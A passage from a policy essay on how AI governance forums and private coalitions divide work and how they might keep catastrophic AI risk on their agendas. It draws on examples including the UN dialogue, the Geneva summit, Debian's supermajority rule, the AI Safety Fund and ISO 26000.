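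More than 1,500 written submissions came in beforehand. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put building countries' capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. This is some evidence that a forum will talk less about danger when governments alone set its priorities. But the submissions don't show how much any group cared about catastrophic risk, because "safety" can also mean protecting children who use chatbots.

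So far the UN forum hasn't led the summits to specialize. The New Delhi summit, held six months after the General Assembly's vote, still covered seven broad themes. La Télé reported that the Swiss minister Albert Rösti said at the July dialogue that one subject Switzerland wanted to stress at its own summit was including everyone in AI, developing countries among them. Delegates from more than 170 countries were discussing the same subject at the dialogue, which took place in the conference center where the Swiss summit will be held.

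The next UN dialogue is in New York in May 2027, a month before the Geneva summit, so the Swiss could leave access and training to the dialogue and spend more of the summit's two days on frontier AI. But the UN has no mandate to hold the dialogue again after that. If it lapses, countries outside the core group will again have good reason to demand that the summits cover everything.

A smaller group has meanwhile formed outside both. In the September 2026 statement on frontier AI, leaders and ministers from 21 countries joined the European Commission in calling for mandatory testing before release and for shared reports of serious incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that they also want UN members to consider a new body that would check compliance and convene governments when AI crosses agreed thresholds. Two years earlier, ministers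 in Seoul had hoped to propose thresholds. The signatories paired these demands with access to scientific expertise for countries in every region, so they offered poorer countries something while focusing on severe risk.

At least seven of the 16 members of Velasco and colleagues' suggested core supported the statement, including Germany, Canada and Singapore. At least six did not: the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India. Countries that choose to join can evidently agree on strong wording, but this group lacks the United States and China, where companies build almost all the leading models.

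Having many forums also lets governments choose the one that suits them. According to Tanner and colleagues, 34 countries joined the United States in June in a statement favoring growth, and 29 signed an agreement in July to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. Each forum can leave catastrophic risk to another, so dividing the work among them only succeeds if one agrees to cover that risk.

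### Rules for private coalitions

Campaign groups and companies can't rely on the General Assembly or a statute, but they can write their own rules before a stronger partner arrives. One option is a founding text that only a large majority can change. Debian, a volunteer project that makes a free operating system, requires three votes in favor for every vote against to amend its founding documents. In 2022 its members used this procedure to depart openly from an old principle and let the official installer include certain proprietary software that many computers need.

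Under such a rule, just over a quarter of the voters can block a change that everyone else wants, even if the founding concern no longer deserves its place. The rule also protects only the text, so a coalition on AI risk could keep a sentence about loss of control while spending all its money on something else.

Members of a broad coalition could protect work on catastrophic risk by earmarking part of their budget for it. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined several philanthropic donors in creating one such earmarked fund, the AI Safety Fund, with more than $10 million for independent research, largely on testing models for dangerous abilities. Earmarked money is unavailable for an urgent new problem, and if the companies being studied supply most of it, they have some influence over which research questions get funded.

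Another rule can limit what donors get in return. The Swiss Federal Council promises that sponsors of the Geneva summit will not influence its strategic direction, official agenda or political outcomes. The promise is useful because the Swiss had planned to offer large sponsors a panel seat in the official program. It may also make sponsorship less attractive, and the government now expects the main event to cost about 6 million francs.

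Shared drafting keeps a rich partner from controlling the text. When the International Organization for Standardization wrote its guidance on social responsibility, ISO 26000, it divided the participants into six groups, including industry, labor, consumers and governments. Brazil and Sweden led the work together so that neither rich nor developing countries would control the drafting alone. About 450 experts took five years, until 2010, to produce voluntary guidance that companies cannot use for certification. A coalition that expects dangerous AI systems within two or three years may not be able to wait that long.

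Members also need to be able to leave, as Access Now left the Partnership on AI. A founding agreement could make leaving easier by requiring the coalition to immediately remove a departing member's name and return any unspent money the member gave for a particular purpose. A partner that needs the other members' reputations would then have more reason to listen to them.

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the members who care most about an organization's decline may be the first to leave, which removes its strongest critics. If the safety groups leave a broad AI coalition, the remaining members will find it easier to drop catastrophic risk. Threatening to leave may therefore do more to keep catastrophic risk on the agenda than leaving would, at least while the other members want the safety groups to stay.
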